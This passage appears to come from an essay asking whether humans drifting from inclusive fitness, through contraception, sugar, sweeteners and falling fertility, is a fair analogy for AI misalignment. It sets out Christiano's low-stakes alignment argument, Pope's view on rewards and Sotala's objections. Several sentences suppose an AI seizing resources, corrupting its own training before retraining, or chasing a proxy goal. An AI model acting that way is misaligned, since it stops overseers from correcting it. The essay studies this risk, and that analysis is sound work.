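Sex with a partner who was visibly pregnant or past menopause is a better candidate. But if the only alternative was abstinence, both options scored 0, so following P didn't reduce fitness unless the time or energy would have been more useful elsewhere. Such sex may even have increased fitness. One of Amory's hypotheses is that repeated sex strengthens a couple's bond, and that their children then do better because both parents look after them. Amory calls this idea speculative, but if it is right, someone following F would also have chosen to have sex.

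In the remaining cases, a person could choose between a fertile partner and a more appealing infertile one. Following P would then have meant having fewer children, so selection could act on the preference. We would expect selection to make signs of fertility more attractive, which would make P a better guide to fertile partners without replacing it with F. This would not protect against contraception, because a young woman on the pill still has the signs of fertility. Similarly, the jewel beetles' preference for a certain colour and texture helped them choose among females, but later led them to try to mate with bottles.

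Distinguishing cases existed for thousands of generations, and selection still did not produce people who pursued fitness itself. Given how little genes can build into a brain, this is some evidence for the two-level explanation, in which the method matters even when coverage is above zero. The evidence is weak because the cases that greatly reduced fitness may have been rare. It also gives little support to the idea that direct training would have produced F from the same cases, because direct training may also keep P when α is low enough.

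### Feedback after the change

A learner may keep receiving feedback after conditions change. Suppose every occasion in the example now offers protected sex. A trainer who still scores the learner on children will score P 0 every time, and direct training will soon move the learner away from P.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a general argument of this kind in *Low stakes alignment*. When conditions change, an AI may behave badly for a while, but if developers keep retraining it on the new cases it will eventually adapt. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, k the delay in decisions before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano argues that the total loss compared with a well-aligned system should grow no faster than

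ρ × k × √T

If T becomes four times as large, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. The standard proof covers a simpler class of learning problems, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

The argument requires that success is measured well and that each decision does little harm. If the new option in the example were permanent sterilisation instead of a condom, a single choice would end the learner's chance of having children, and feedback would come too late. The equivalent for an AI would be seizing resources or corrupting its own training process before anyone could retrain it. Christiano also warns that things can go badly wrong through thousands of small changes if people can't understand what the AI is doing and so can't score it properly.

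Lifetime learning has a different effect, because the brain's feedback concerns pleasure instead of children. Protected sex returns 10 and unprotected sex returns 6, so experience strengthens P's new choice, and more frequent feedback strengthens it faster. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives a similar case among seabirds called gannets. They learn to follow fishing boats and eat discarded fish, which are poor food for their chicks. To stop, they would have to learn to avoid something that still seems rewarding. Other animals never see the result. A frog often leaves a pond after laying her eggs, so if the pond dries up and her tadpoles die, she can't learn to choose a deeper one. People can see that they have no children, but this only changes their behaviour if they want some.

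Selection favors traits that lead people to leave more children, but it only slightly changes how common those traits are in each generation, as *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* notes. Suppose an inherited variant makes people want children more, and its carriers leave 10% more surviving children than everyone else. If one person in 1,000 has it at first and children simply inherit it from their parents, it will take about 72 generations to reach half the population, or more than 1,400 years at 20 years per generation.

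In the strict version of the example, followers of P leave no children, so selection would remove P in one generation if somebody already followed F. If nobody did, the population would die out. Real animals can face that danger too. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* notes that a trap can drive a population extinct if its numbers fall too far before it adapts.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

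Both causes contributed, but the explanations differ on whether direct training with dense feedback would have kept humans from departing from inclusive fitness. It would have under the strong two-level explanation, but under the changed-environment explanation it might not have unless the training included cases that distinguish inclusive fitness from the things that usually accompanied it.

Evidence from animals can't settle that disagreement. Robertson and Blumstein found 43 studies documenting evolutionary traps in 100 species, but selection shaped all of those species. Evidence about people can show how much the changed environment mattered, but evidence about direct training has to come from artificial systems. The explanations lead to the following predictions.

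1. If a change of conditions triggered the departure, the departure should begin when and where the relevant conditions changed. The two-level structure alone predicts no particular date, but a departure that began well before any relevant change would count against the changed-environment explanation.
2. Restoring the old conditions should restore the old behaviour even if the drives stay the same, as it did with the beetles. If the indirect method were enough by itself, the departure should continue.
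3. If selection acts for long enough in an environment that contains the new option, it should produce drives that cope with that option, although its method is as indirect as ever. If the indirect method is the main problem, a large departure should remain.
4. Agents that developers train directly, with dense feedback but no distinguishing cases, should sometimes pursue a proxy goal in new conditions. The strong two-level explanation predicts that they will rarely or never do so.
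5. Adding distinguishing cases to an agent's training should reduce its pursuit of proxy goals more than adding the same number of familiar cases. If sparse feedback is the main problem, familiar cases should help as well.
6. After a change, directly trained agents that still receive feedback on the intended goal should recover much faster than people, whose brains still reward the proxy. If the agents recovered no faster, the two-level structure could not explain why the human departure lasts.

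## Is the taste for sugar a case of an old drive in a new environment?

The taste for sugar is an old drive, and there is good evidence that modern food has made it bad for people's health. The evidence that it now lowers their inclusive fitness is much weaker, so it is a poorer example of humans departing from inclusive fitness than you would expect from how often it is cited.

### From the tongue to a preference

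The inborn reward for sweetness starts at a receptor on the tongue, and nerves carry the signal to the brain. Children then learn from experience where to find sweet food, so a child today learns where the biscuits are kept rather than where figs grow.

The gut supplies a second, slower signal. Mice that can't taste sweetness still come to prefer sugar water to plain water, because sensors in the gut detect the swallowed sugar.

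Animals that have no use for the sweet receptor seem to lose it. *Do Striped Hyenas Have a Sweet Tooth?* mentions that several carnivores have lost a taste receptor, and cats, which eat almost nothing but meat, can't taste sugar. Humans kept their sweet receptor, which suggests that sweetness was a useful guide for ancestors who ate fruit and honey.

### Honey and shop sugar

The diet of the Hadza of northern Tanzania, many of whom still live mainly by hunting and gathering, gives a rough idea of how much sugar foragers can get. *Oral health in transition* estimates that honey and bee larvae supply 11–15% of the calories of Hadza living in the bush, and that wild plants, including figs, berries and baobab fruit, supply another 46–53%. *Dietary Transitions and Health Outcomes in Four Populations* reports that obesity and diabetes are rare among the Hadza.

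The British figures come from the end of food rationing. According to Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception*, the average adult ate 41 grams of sugar a day in early 1953, when the government still rationed it, and about 80 grams by the third quarter of 1954. Pregnant and breastfeeding women now average more than 80 grams of added sugar, about three times the recommended amount. A gram of sugar contains about 4 calories, so in a diet of 2,500 calories a day, 80 grams supplies

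80 × 4 / 2,500 = 12.8%

of the total. That is about the same share as the Hadza get from honey and larvae. The ration of 41 grams supplied less than 7%, so British people under rationing probably ate less sugar, as a share of their diet, than some foragers do.

The Hadza are one modern people in a place with plenty of bees, and other foragers may get far less honey. Even so, the comparison makes it unlikely that only the quantity of sugar changed. A Hadza who wants honey has to find a nest, probably after a long walk, and deal with the bees, while someone in a city can eat sweet food all day without getting up. The foods that contain the sugar are also different. *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology* notes that in the United States about 90% of the calories from added sugar come from ultra-processed foods, which are industrial products such as soft drinks and packaged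 snacks. These foods supply more than half of the calories Americans eat.

### Same genes, different food

British sugar consumption nearly doubled in about 18 months, far too fast for genetic change to explain it. People had already wanted more sugar, but rationing had kept them from getting it.

Gracner, Boone and Gertler (2024) used the end of sugar rationing in September 1953 to study how sugar affects health. They compared adults in UK Biobank, a health database of about half a million British volunteers, who were conceived just before rationing ended with those conceived just after. Early-life rationing reduced the risk of type 2 diabetes by about 35% and the risk of high blood pressure by about 20%. Among people who developed these conditions, it delayed diabetes by four years and high blood pressure by two. Rationing before birth accounted for about a third of the reduction in risk.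 The benefit grew with rationing after birth, especially from about six months, when babies start to eat solid food.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern for heart disease. People whose mothers were on rations during pregnancy, and who then lived under rationing for their first one or two years, had a 20% lower risk of cardiovascular disease than people who never lived under it.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cardiovascular health*, several experts were sceptical of this result, and most of their objections apply to the diabetes study too. Gunter Kuhnle pointed out that nobody had measured how much sugar any of these people ate. Tom Sanders noted that the change was less sudden than it looks, because syrup and chocolate biscuits came off the ration in 1950 and sweets in February 1953. Rationing of fats and meat also continued into 1954, so the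 older children may have eaten less saturated fat and salt as toddlers. In the study's favour, the statistician Stephen Burgess observed that families didn't choose whether to live under rationing, which removes many of the usual differences between people who eat a lot of sugar and people who don't. The researchers also found no similar difference in diseases that sugar isn't thought to cause.

Sanders's objection matters much more for deciding whether to tax sugar than it does here, because if fat or salt did some of the damage, the cause was still a change in the food supply. A bigger limitation is that the studies cover a period of life when children hardly choose their own food. Sugar could harm a fetus or a baby directly, regardless of what the child later likes to eat.

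Some evidence suggests that eating sugar early in life also affects appetite. *The Sweet Life* (Gertler and Gracner, 2022) identifies higher sugar consumption throughout life as a likely reason why people born after rationing had worse health. If this is right, sweet food in infancy helped train a taste that still affected their diets fifty years later.

Genes still matter, as a follow-up study of 46,914 people shows. Gracner, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Life Sugar Restrictions Reduce Genetic Disparities in Adult Adiposity*, gave each person a score based on genetic variants that predict body weight, many of which affect appetite or the response to reward. The scores were distributed in the same way among people born before and after the change. Among those who had never lived under rationing, 4.3% of the third with the lowest scores had obesity, compared with 16.2% of the third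 with the highest. (The researchers counted people as having obesity if they were as fat as the fattest tenth of the group that never lived under rationing.)

Rationing up to age two cut the overall rate of obesity by 3.2 percentage points, or about 30%. It made no detectable difference to people with low genetic risk, but cut the rate by 4.5 points in the other two-thirds. Plentiful sugar did the most harm to people whose genes made them prone to gain weight, and those genes did less harm when sugar was scarce. The pleasure rule and protected sex interact in the same kind of way. However, the result came from measures of fat around the trunk, and the researchers found no effect on body mass index (weight relative to height) by itself.

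*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled trial that tested two diets on the same 20 adults. They lived in a research hospital for four weeks, spending two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on unprocessed food, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, according to the review *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*. They gained 0.9 kilos on that diet and lost 0.9 kilos on the unprocessed one.

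The trial shows that changing the food can quickly change how much the same person eats, but it provides little evidence about sugar. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* explains that the researchers matched the sugar content of the two diets and that the participants rated them as equally pleasant. So people didn't overeat simply because the food tasted better. Perhaps they overate because it was softer and they could eat it faster.

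The effect may also be smaller in ordinary life. In the English trial *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, 55 adults spent eight weeks on each kind of food, and both diets followed official advice. They lost weight on both diets, about 2% on minimally processed food and about 1% on ultra-processed food.

### Health and fitness

None of these results shows that sugar makes people leave fewer copies of their genes. Type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure usually appear in middle age or later, after most people have had their children.

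Illness at that age can still affect selection, because some people fall ill early and because parents and grandparents who stay healthy can help relatives. Drenos and Kirkwood (2010), in *Selection on Alleles Affecting Human Longevity and Late-Life Disease*, simulated selection on a gene that affects the risk of heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. They predicted that one variant would slowly become rarer, because it does harm across a range of ages, some of them early enough to affect selection.

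The best-known evidence on weight suggests the opposite. NESCent's *Are humans still evolving?* reports that Byars and colleagues (2010) analysed medical data on more than 2,000 women in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running survey of a town in Massachusetts. They found selection towards slightly shorter, stouter women. Douglas Ewbank, who did the statistical analysis, told Time that by 2409 Framingham women would be about 2 centimetres shorter and 1 kilo heavier than without selection. He added that a new school-lunch programme could wipe out the change. Participants in Hall's trial gained nearly as much weight in two weeks as Ewbank projected selection would add by 2409.

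The Framingham result doesn't show that being heavier helps women have children, because it may partly reflect weight that women gained through pregnancy. Obesity also makes it harder to have children. It can disrupt ovulation and raise the risk of miscarriage, and men with obesity tend to have lower testosterone. These effects could easily be compatible with the Framingham result, since a few extra kilos might not harm fertility even though severe obesity does. In a population that uses contraception, a couple who take longer to conceive may also still have the two children they wanted.

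Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, studied 409,629 people in modern Britain and found that genetic scores predicting better health, more education and higher earnings also predict fewer children. They explain this mainly through economics, because people who can earn more give up more income when they take time off to raise a family. This is a reason not to treat damage to health as a measure of lost fitness.

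Sweetness was probably a fairly reliable sign of useful food for our ancestors, but it is now a poor guide to a healthy diet. Sugar may also lower fitness, especially through severe obesity, but probably much less than choosing to have fewer children does.

### Pope's lesson from ice cream

Yudkowsky also makes his argument with ice cream. People evolved to want things like honey and cooked gazelle, and then encountered a food with more sugar, fat and salt together than anything their ancestors ate. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope accepts most of this history but draws a different conclusion. When a person tries ice cream, inherited circuits produce a reward, which makes the person more likely to seek it out again. Without the reward, the preference would not form. He therefore advises developers, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He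 doesn't think this is easy, because developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

This account convincingly explains how someone comes to like ice cream, but not why liking it became a problem. When the circuits evolved, they rewarded people for eating food that helped them survive. Ice cream didn't exist, so selection could not have shaped the circuits to withhold the reward from it. Eating as much sugar and fat as possible became a problem only after the food supply changed, but the circuits kept rewarding it. Pope's account therefore needs the changed environment as well as the inherited reward.

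Replies to *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* make much the same point. One commenter observes that an AI that was never rewarded for a bad action in training could still discover such a reward afterwards, just as people discovered ice cream. Another points out, in effect, that a liking for nourishing food and a liking for sugar and fat led to the same choices until ice cream was invented. Pope's rule would have helped only if whoever set the rewards had foreseen what people would be able to eat.

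The problem is harder because, in Pope's own account, companies can make money from foods that people crave, so they look for recipes that trigger the reward as strongly as possible. Most new substances don't appeal to the taste for sugar, but food companies sell the few that do. Pope describes how some chatbot users similarly search for prompts that make a model misbehave. He wrote that ChatGPT behaved as its makers intended in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter.

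He argues that what matters is whether a system seeks or avoids inputs that would corrupt its values. People try to avoid being tortured into acting against their morals, and he thinks an AI could similarly learn to protect itself. Ice cream is an awkward case for this argument because people seek it out.

### Sweetness without sugar

Artificial sweeteners are a clearer example than ice cream. Ice cream still provides the energy that made sweetness worth pursuing, but people who eat it usually have enough energy already. Sucralose activates the sweet receptor but provides no energy. Leslie Hough's group at Queen Elizabeth College in London discovered it in 1976, far too recently for selection to have shaped how people respond to it.

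People who add sucralose to their coffee must like sweetness for its own sake, even when they know it brings no food. They would use sugar if they wanted energy, and they would leave the coffee unsweetened if they only wanted to avoid it. In the old environment, hardly anyone could have chosen sweetness without energy, because sweetness nearly always came with sugar.

Sucralose doesn't completely separate sugar's appeal from its calories, because it doesn't trigger the gut's response to sugar. Mice given a choice between sugar and a sweetener tend to settle on the sugar over time. Selection evidently produced a partial check on whether food follows a sweet taste, but in people the check is too weak to put them off diet drinks.

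Sucralose probably does little harm to anyone's fitness, and may even help a person who would otherwise eat too much sugar. People use it deliberately, as they do contraception, but they give up only a few calories, which most of them want to avoid.

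## What changed when people began to have fewer children?

People began to have fewer children as more children survived, raising each child became more expensive, and small families became normal among the people they knew. Modern contraceptives made small families much easier to achieve, but births in Europe had been falling long before anyone could buy the pill. The order of events matters because contraception is the usual example of how people departed from inclusive fitness, and Yudkowsky's argument about timing relies on it.

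Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and birth rates stayed as they are. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world rate at about 2.25, down from about 5 in the 1960s. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the rate at which a population with low mortality replaces itself, and nearly a fifth are below 1.4.

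### Births among foragers and farmers

Having babies as fast as possible is rarely the best way to leave descendants, because the babies compete for milk, food and attention. As an invented example, suppose a woman has 20 fertile years. If she gives birth every two years and 30% of her ten children survive, she raises three. If she gives birth every four years and 70% of her five children survive, she raises 3.5 on average.

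In the 1980s the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones used records of the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari, to test whether real births follow this logic. !Kung women typically waited about four years between births, which he calculated was close to the interval that would leave the most surviving children. *Inter-birth intervals* (Blurton Jones, 2016) quotes a !Kung saying that a woman who has one baby straight after another has a permanent backache.

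Other anthropologists doubted that the !Kung result was general, or even right. Henry Harpending argued that !Kung women had few children largely because many of them had become infertile. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado ran a similar test among the Ache of Paraguay and found that short intervals between births did little harm, so Ache women could have raised more children by having them much closer together. Blurton Jones interprets this to mean that Ache women somehow kept feeding the older child. He adds that in many other populations, closely spaced births are associated with more illness and death.

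All of these comparisons have the same weakness. Strong, well-fed women may have babies faster, and their children would survive well anyway, which would make short intervals look safer than they are for other women. *When not to have another baby* (Mace, 2014) mentions that mothers of twins in rural Gambia lost many children but still had greater lifetime reproductive success than other mothers. Perhaps most Gambian women were having too few children to maximise fitness, or perhaps stronger women are more likely to have twins.

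CARTA's *Inter-birth Intervals* reports that, in societies that don't deliberately limit births, foragers typically have children three to four years apart and farmers about two years apart. Both intervals could be near the best for their conditions, since a farmer's children can do useful work and she doesn't have to carry them on long foraging trips.

The Hadza give an idea of the totals. Blurton Jones (2024), in *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography and Evolutionary Ecology*, reports a total fertility rate of 6.1 and a life expectancy at birth of about 33 years, not very different from Europe before the late 1700s. The population was growing by around 1.5% a year. If a generation lasts 28 years, each generation was larger than the last by a factor of

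1.015^28 ≈ 1.5

so a woman who had six children probably saw about three of them reach adulthood.

No population can grow by 1.5% a year for long. At that rate, a thousand people would have more descendants than there are people alive today in less than 1,100 years. Over most of human history, the average woman must therefore have raised only slightly more than two children. The average woman today has 2.25, nearly all of whom survive, so she raises about as many as her distant ancestors did. The big change is that she could raise far more. People have departed from inclusive fitness by having far fewer children than their food, medicine and money would support.

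Some people in farming societies, including priests, monks and nuns, had no children. Mace suggests that sending some children into the army or the church let a family leave its farm undivided to one heir. A man is related by 1/2 to his own children and by 1/4 to his brother's, so becoming a priest raises his inclusive fitness only if his brother can raise more than two extra children on the undivided farm for each child the priest forgoes. His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so their fitness rises if the brother raises more than one. Mace notes that parents often had a good deal of control over whether and when their children married, so some celibacy may have served the parents' fitness at the child's expense.

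Foragers and farmers probably had close to the number of children that would maximize their inclusive fitness, but the evidence is too weak to show that they reached that number.

### Contraception

The simplest account of the decline is that selection gave people a desire for sex, sex used to produce children, and contraception let people have sex without having children. Colleran (2016) reports in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that many evolutionary psychologists think along these lines, but that almost no theoretical work on fertility decline takes this perspective.

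Some of the best evidence for this comes from Quebec. Pérusse's *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* compared men's social status with their sex lives and number of children. Higher-status men didn't have more children, but Pérusse estimated that their pattern of sex would have led to more conceptions if nobody had used contraception. Status seems to have given these men more chances to conceive, as it does for males in most social species. Pérusse thought monogamy also helped explain why they didn't have more children, because a man with one wife can't use his status to have children with several women.

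The Quebec result shows that old drives for sex and status still operate, but it doesn't explain why the men and their partners used contraception. The history of births is more useful for that question, and it fits the simple account badly. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* (Alvergne and Stevens, 2021) describes modern contraception as neither necessary nor sufficient for a decline in fertility. Fertility in Europe began to decline about two centuries before the pill went on sale. In many parts of sub-Saharan Africa, people can get modern contraceptives, yet fertility remains high on average.

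The European Fertility Project, which the demographer Ansley Coale led at Princeton, mapped the decline in fertility province by province. The decline began in France. In most provinces elsewhere, fertility within marriage began its lasting fall between about 1890 and 1920, when couples relied mainly on withdrawal, abstinence and abortion. Fertility began to fall at around the same time in provinces at very different levels of industrial development, and it often fell together in neighbouring provinces that shared a language.

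Any Stone Age couple could have used withdrawal or abstinence, so the early decline in births, unlike the use of sucralose, didn't depend on a new option. More Europeans wanted to limit births in 1900 than in their great-grandparents' time, though they had few new ways to do it.

Modern contraceptive methods still matter, because they are much more reliable than older ones and reduce pleasure less. Alvergne and Stevens cite a review of 63 developing countries which found that family planning programmes lower fertility by helping women who already want to avoid pregnancy and by persuading others of the benefits of small families. *Downside of Fertility* describes a change in the opposite direction in Romania, where the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu suddenly abolished legal abortion. This caused a spike in births but no sustained increase. If access to birth control had been the main cause of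 small families, restricting it should have had a more lasting effect. Presumably Romanians still wanted few children and found other ways to avoid having them.

### Survival, costs, status and ideas

Researchers have proposed several other changes that could have made people want fewer children.

| What changed | Why people would have fewer children |
|---|---|
| More children survive | Parents need fewer births to be confident that some will grow up |
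| Skilled work pays better | Parents spend more on each child, so they can afford fewer |
| Competition for status has no natural limit | People postpone children to get ahead, and want their children to get ahead |
| People live among fewer relatives | Fewer of the people they talk to encourage them to have children |
| Successful people have small families | Others copy them |

Falling child mortality can reduce births even if parents' goals stay the same. Suppose parents want to be at least 95% sure that two children will grow up. If each child has a 60% chance of surviving, five births are too few, but six are enough:

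1 − 0.4^6 − (6 × 0.6 × 0.4^5) ≈ 0.96

If each child has a 99% chance of surviving, two births are enough for parents who want at least two surviving children, because there is about a 98% chance that both survive. These parents raise almost exactly two children on average, while parents who have six births at a 60% survival rate raise 3.6. The same goal therefore led people to raise more than two children when many died, but no longer does when few die. This can't be the whole explanation, because births fell before infant deaths did in parts of Europe. The goal also gives parents no reason to stop at one child.

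Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) put more weight on wages and education. Forager parents have always had to invest in their children's skills, but in a modern economy pay depends heavily on schooling, and parents can spend almost any amount on it. Consumer goods give people another reason to delay having children. Kaplan and colleagues argue that people now have fewer children and more wealth than would maximise their fitness. They attribute the later fall in fertility below replacement level to new technology, which increased the rewards of education and training for both women and men and made paid work more attractive relative to work at home.

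There is good evidence that children compete for their parents' investment. In a large study by Mace and David Lawson, British children with many siblings were shorter, did worse in exams and received much less of their parents' time, even though schools and health care were free. Some evidence suggests that this competition is stronger in wealthier households. Mace also suggests that investment in children can escalate. A degree gives a child less of an advantage when most other children have one, so parents who want theirs to stay ahead have to spend more.

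The role of relatives is harder to test. Relatives share genes with a couple's future children, so selection could have shaped them to encourage births. A person who moves to a city may hear less of that encouragement. Mace's research in the Gambia suggested that women had more children when their husband's mother was around. But people who move to cities also change jobs, schools and incomes, so it is difficult to separate the effect of living away from relatives from the effects of those other changes.

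Cultural explanations start from the fact that people pick up many of their desires from one another. Copying successful people is usually a good way to learn, because it saves people from having to try everything themselves. But if people get prestigious jobs partly by studying into their late twenties and having children late, those who copy them may have small families too, including many who never get such jobs.

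Researchers have tried to compare the effects of costs and copying within single populations. In rural Ethiopia, Mace and colleagues found that religion influenced a woman's decision to start using contraception, but they found little sign that friends or relatives did. People with land to leave to their children were also more likely to use it. A study in Bangladesh found an effect of heritable wealth but not of cultural transmission, which it measured by rough indicators such as whether people listened to the radio. In 22 Polish villages, Colleran and colleagues found that the level of education in a woman's village was as closely linked to her fertility as her own social and economic position, which suggests that neighbours influenced women.

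These results conflict less if different causes mattered at different times. Colleran distinguishes between how low fertility begins, how it spreads and how it persists. Rising costs might lead a few educated families to have fewer children. People whose costs had hardly changed might then copy them, and new ways of life might keep fertility low long afterwards.

All of these accounts describe a change in the environment, so timing is a weak test of the changed-environment explanation. With five candidate causes spread over two centuries, almost any date for the decline would follow some relevant change. The timing does rule out a simple version in which the pill caused the whole decline. People also farmed for about 10,000 years without a lasting worldwide decline, then had one as schooling, wages and survival changed, which gives the explanation some support. But the Princeton provinces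 show that no particular level of industrial development triggered the decline.

### Whether small families pay off later

Having few children might still maximise fitness in the long run. If children from small families are richer and healthier, they might have more children themselves, or their descendants might survive a disaster that kills everyone else. In that case people wouldn't have departed from fitness.

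Collins points out in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* that a gain in wealth or education counts towards fitness only if it eventually leads to more children. For a person with two children to have as many grandchildren as a person with four, each of the two must have twice as many children as each of the four.

Kaplan's group looked for such a gain among about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The children of men with smaller families got more education and earned more, but didn't have more children of their own. The study covered only two generations of offspring, so a benefit could still have appeared later.

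Goodman, Koupil and Lawson followed families for longer in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012). They began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their descendants up to 2009. By then the grandchildren's generation was complete and most of the great-grandchildren had yet to be born. The original group had an average of 1.7 children each, and those children had 1.8.

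Because many descendants could still have children, Goodman and colleagues also estimated future births. For each living descendant, they multiplied the number of further children that person could expect to have by the person's genetic relatedness to the original cohort member, which is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/8 for a great-grandchild. If someone has three grandchildren who can each expect one more child, and two great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8, the total is

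3 × 1/4 × 1 + 2 × 1/8 × 1.8 = 1.2

Small families had social advantages. People from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) higher than those from families of seven or more. They also had higher incomes and were much more likely to go to university. The benefits were largest for families that already had high status, and most were still detectable two generations later.

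None of this produced more descendants. The number of grandchildren and estimated fitness both rose in an almost straight line with the number of children, even for the largest families. The Swedish pattern was close to what would happen if children from families of every size went on to have the average 1.8 children each. A person with two children would then have 3.6 grandchildren, and a person with six would have 10.8. The family size that would have maximised fitness was therefore far above the 1.7 children that people had on average.

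The study also suggests that counting descendants too early can be misleading. Families of lower status had more great-grandchildren by 2009, but mainly because they had children younger. They didn't have more children in total. Goodman and colleagues note that when each generation is smaller than the one before, a family with short generations may die out sooner.

A benefit might still appear over a longer period. The Swedes lived in an unusually equal country with a strong welfare state, and it had no famine or invasion during the period studied. If wealth protects a family line only in rare disasters, four generations without one wouldn't show the benefit. But Colleran notes that researchers who modelled this possibility found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which families that had few children, late in life, would outlast those that had many early. She found no evidence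 that small families ever catch up in number of descendants.

Striving for wealth and status is therefore a better example than sugar of a drive that persisted while its results changed. Goodman and colleagues report that richer men had more children across a range of pre-industrial societies. In the Swedish study, men from high-status families still had somewhat more children than others, mainly because fewer of them were childless, but this advantage was gone by the next generation. Many people now have fewer children in order to gain status, and that status doesn't lead to enough additional children later to make up for it.

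### Wanting children

Sotala thinks all this exaggerates how far people have moved from what selection favoured. He argues that wanting sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a newborn dies unless somebody wants to keep it alive. Selection therefore also gave people a desire to have and care for children, and that desire survives. He cites a 2022 poll in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, which leaves 78% who had children or wanted them. In his view, people have always weighed children against other things, and today's conditions have only changed the balance.

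Contraception gets too much of the attention, and studies of why women stop using it support this view. Alvergne and Stevens report that the most common fear about a contraceptive is that it will cause infertility, which people who cared only about sex would have no reason to fear. This fear is especially strong among young women who have no children yet.

People can want children without wanting as many as possible. Tomáš Sobotka and Éva Beaujouan found in *Two Is Best?* (2014) that two children is the usual ideal throughout Europe. Many Europeans have fewer than they want, sometimes because, as Mace notes, women spend so long on their education that they start trying too late. But even if they all had as many as they wanted, they would have far fewer than the Swedish results suggest would maximise fitness, so most of the gap comes from people wanting small families.

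Sotala also argues that contraception was nothing new because foragers could limit their families by infanticide, but the comparison is weak. Infanticide comes only after a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. Among the !Kung it happened in about 1% of births, and the women said they did it to protect the children they already had and to avoid raising babies who were unlikely to live. That could easily have increased their fitness.

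Sotala takes a related suggestion from the economist Robin Hanson, that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers, who had children less often than farmers. Birth intervals give this some support, but the total number of children doesn't. Hadza women have about six children each, so a country where women have 1.5 isn't returning to forager family sizes.

Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, notes that people have become extraordinarily numerous and might one day spread to other stars. If selection favours whatever continues to exist, she argues, humans may turn out to be doing very well by that standard. Critics reply that natural selection acts on the relative success of genes within a population, not on the survival of the species as such. Grace's point is more persuasive as a claim about outcomes. A population of eight billion is hardly a catastrophe for human genes, and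 most other drives, such as avoiding injury, still do roughly what they used to do. But the population grew so much because death rates fell faster than birth rates, and it will eventually shrink if fertility stays below replacement.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares answers by asking whether you would give up your enjoyment of everything you see in return for more descendants. He suggests that people who hesitate do so because they like seeing things, not because they are calculating how many relatives they would gain. He also considers the reply that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, since selection would already have made it. That may have been true once, but in modern Sweden, wanting four children instead of two would be a fairly small change and would roughly double a person's descendants.

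Sotala's evidence limits what the human case can show about AI. An AI that departed from its training as people have departed from inclusive fitness would still care about much of what its trainers wanted, but would give it less weight than they hoped. Whether that would be tolerable depends on how much harm the difference could do.

### Selection on fertility today

Because nearly all children in rich countries survive, differences in family size are now among the main ways that selection acts on people there. Goodman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between a person's number of children and their estimated long-term fitness, so counting children is a fair way to measure this selection.

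If the desire for a large family is partly inherited, fertility should rise again. Large families contribute more than their share of the next generation. Suppose the average adult has 1.6 children and the variance (the average squared difference from that figure) is also 1.6. If we go through the children instead and ask how many children each one's mother had, the average is higher:

1.6 + 1.6 / 1.6 = 2.6

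The average child comes from a family with one more child than the average adult has. If a tenth of that difference passes to the children through their genes, the next generation will have 1.7 children each on average. At that rate, the average would take five generations, or about 150 years, to reach 2.1. If three tenths passes on, it would take about 50 years.

Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common genetic variants account for about 10% of the differences in family size among British and Dutch women. Parents also pass on religion and ideas about family life, which can speed up shifts in family size without any genetic change.

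In 2019, Jason Collins and Lionel Page added inherited fertility to the UN's population forecasts. In their forecasts, fertility in countries with small families rises as people from larger families make up more of the population, whereas the UN had assumed it would settle around a long-term average. They therefore project a larger world population than the UN did. In a 2014 model by Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist, fertility also rises if ways of life stay the same, because children tend to resemble their parents. But it can stay low indefinitely if new ways of life that lead to small families keep appearing quickly enough.

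The traits that selection favours also vary between countries. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that genetic scores for education and earnings predict smaller families in Britain. Swedish conscripts show roughly the opposite pattern for measured ability. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* reports that men in the lowest group on a cognitive test had 0.58 fewer children than their brothers with average scores, and men in the highest group had 0.14 more. Because a trait's effect on family size may change with time and place, a steady genetic recovery is less certain.

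Low fertility could make recovery harder. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* (2024) sets out the hypothesis that small families, together with exposure to toxic chemicals, may alter human genes in ways that reduce the ability to conceive. When couples had as many children as they could, those who conceived easily had many more than those who didn't. That advantage shrinks if most couples stop at two, so genes that make conception difficult can become more common.

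A recovery in birth rates would support the changed-environment explanation if it happened because selection had strengthened people's desire for children. Selection's method would still be indirect, because people could want children more strongly without necessarily wanting copies of their genes. The recovery would also take generations, so the indirect method would help to explain why the departure from inclusive fitness lasted so long.

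If religion and family values caused the recovery in fertility, people's inherited drives might not have changed at all, and the recovery would tell us little about what selection can do. A failure to recover wouldn't show that the indirect method is enough to keep people away from inclusive fitness, either. If Kolk and colleagues are right about new ways of life, conditions may never stay the same long enough for selection to catch up.

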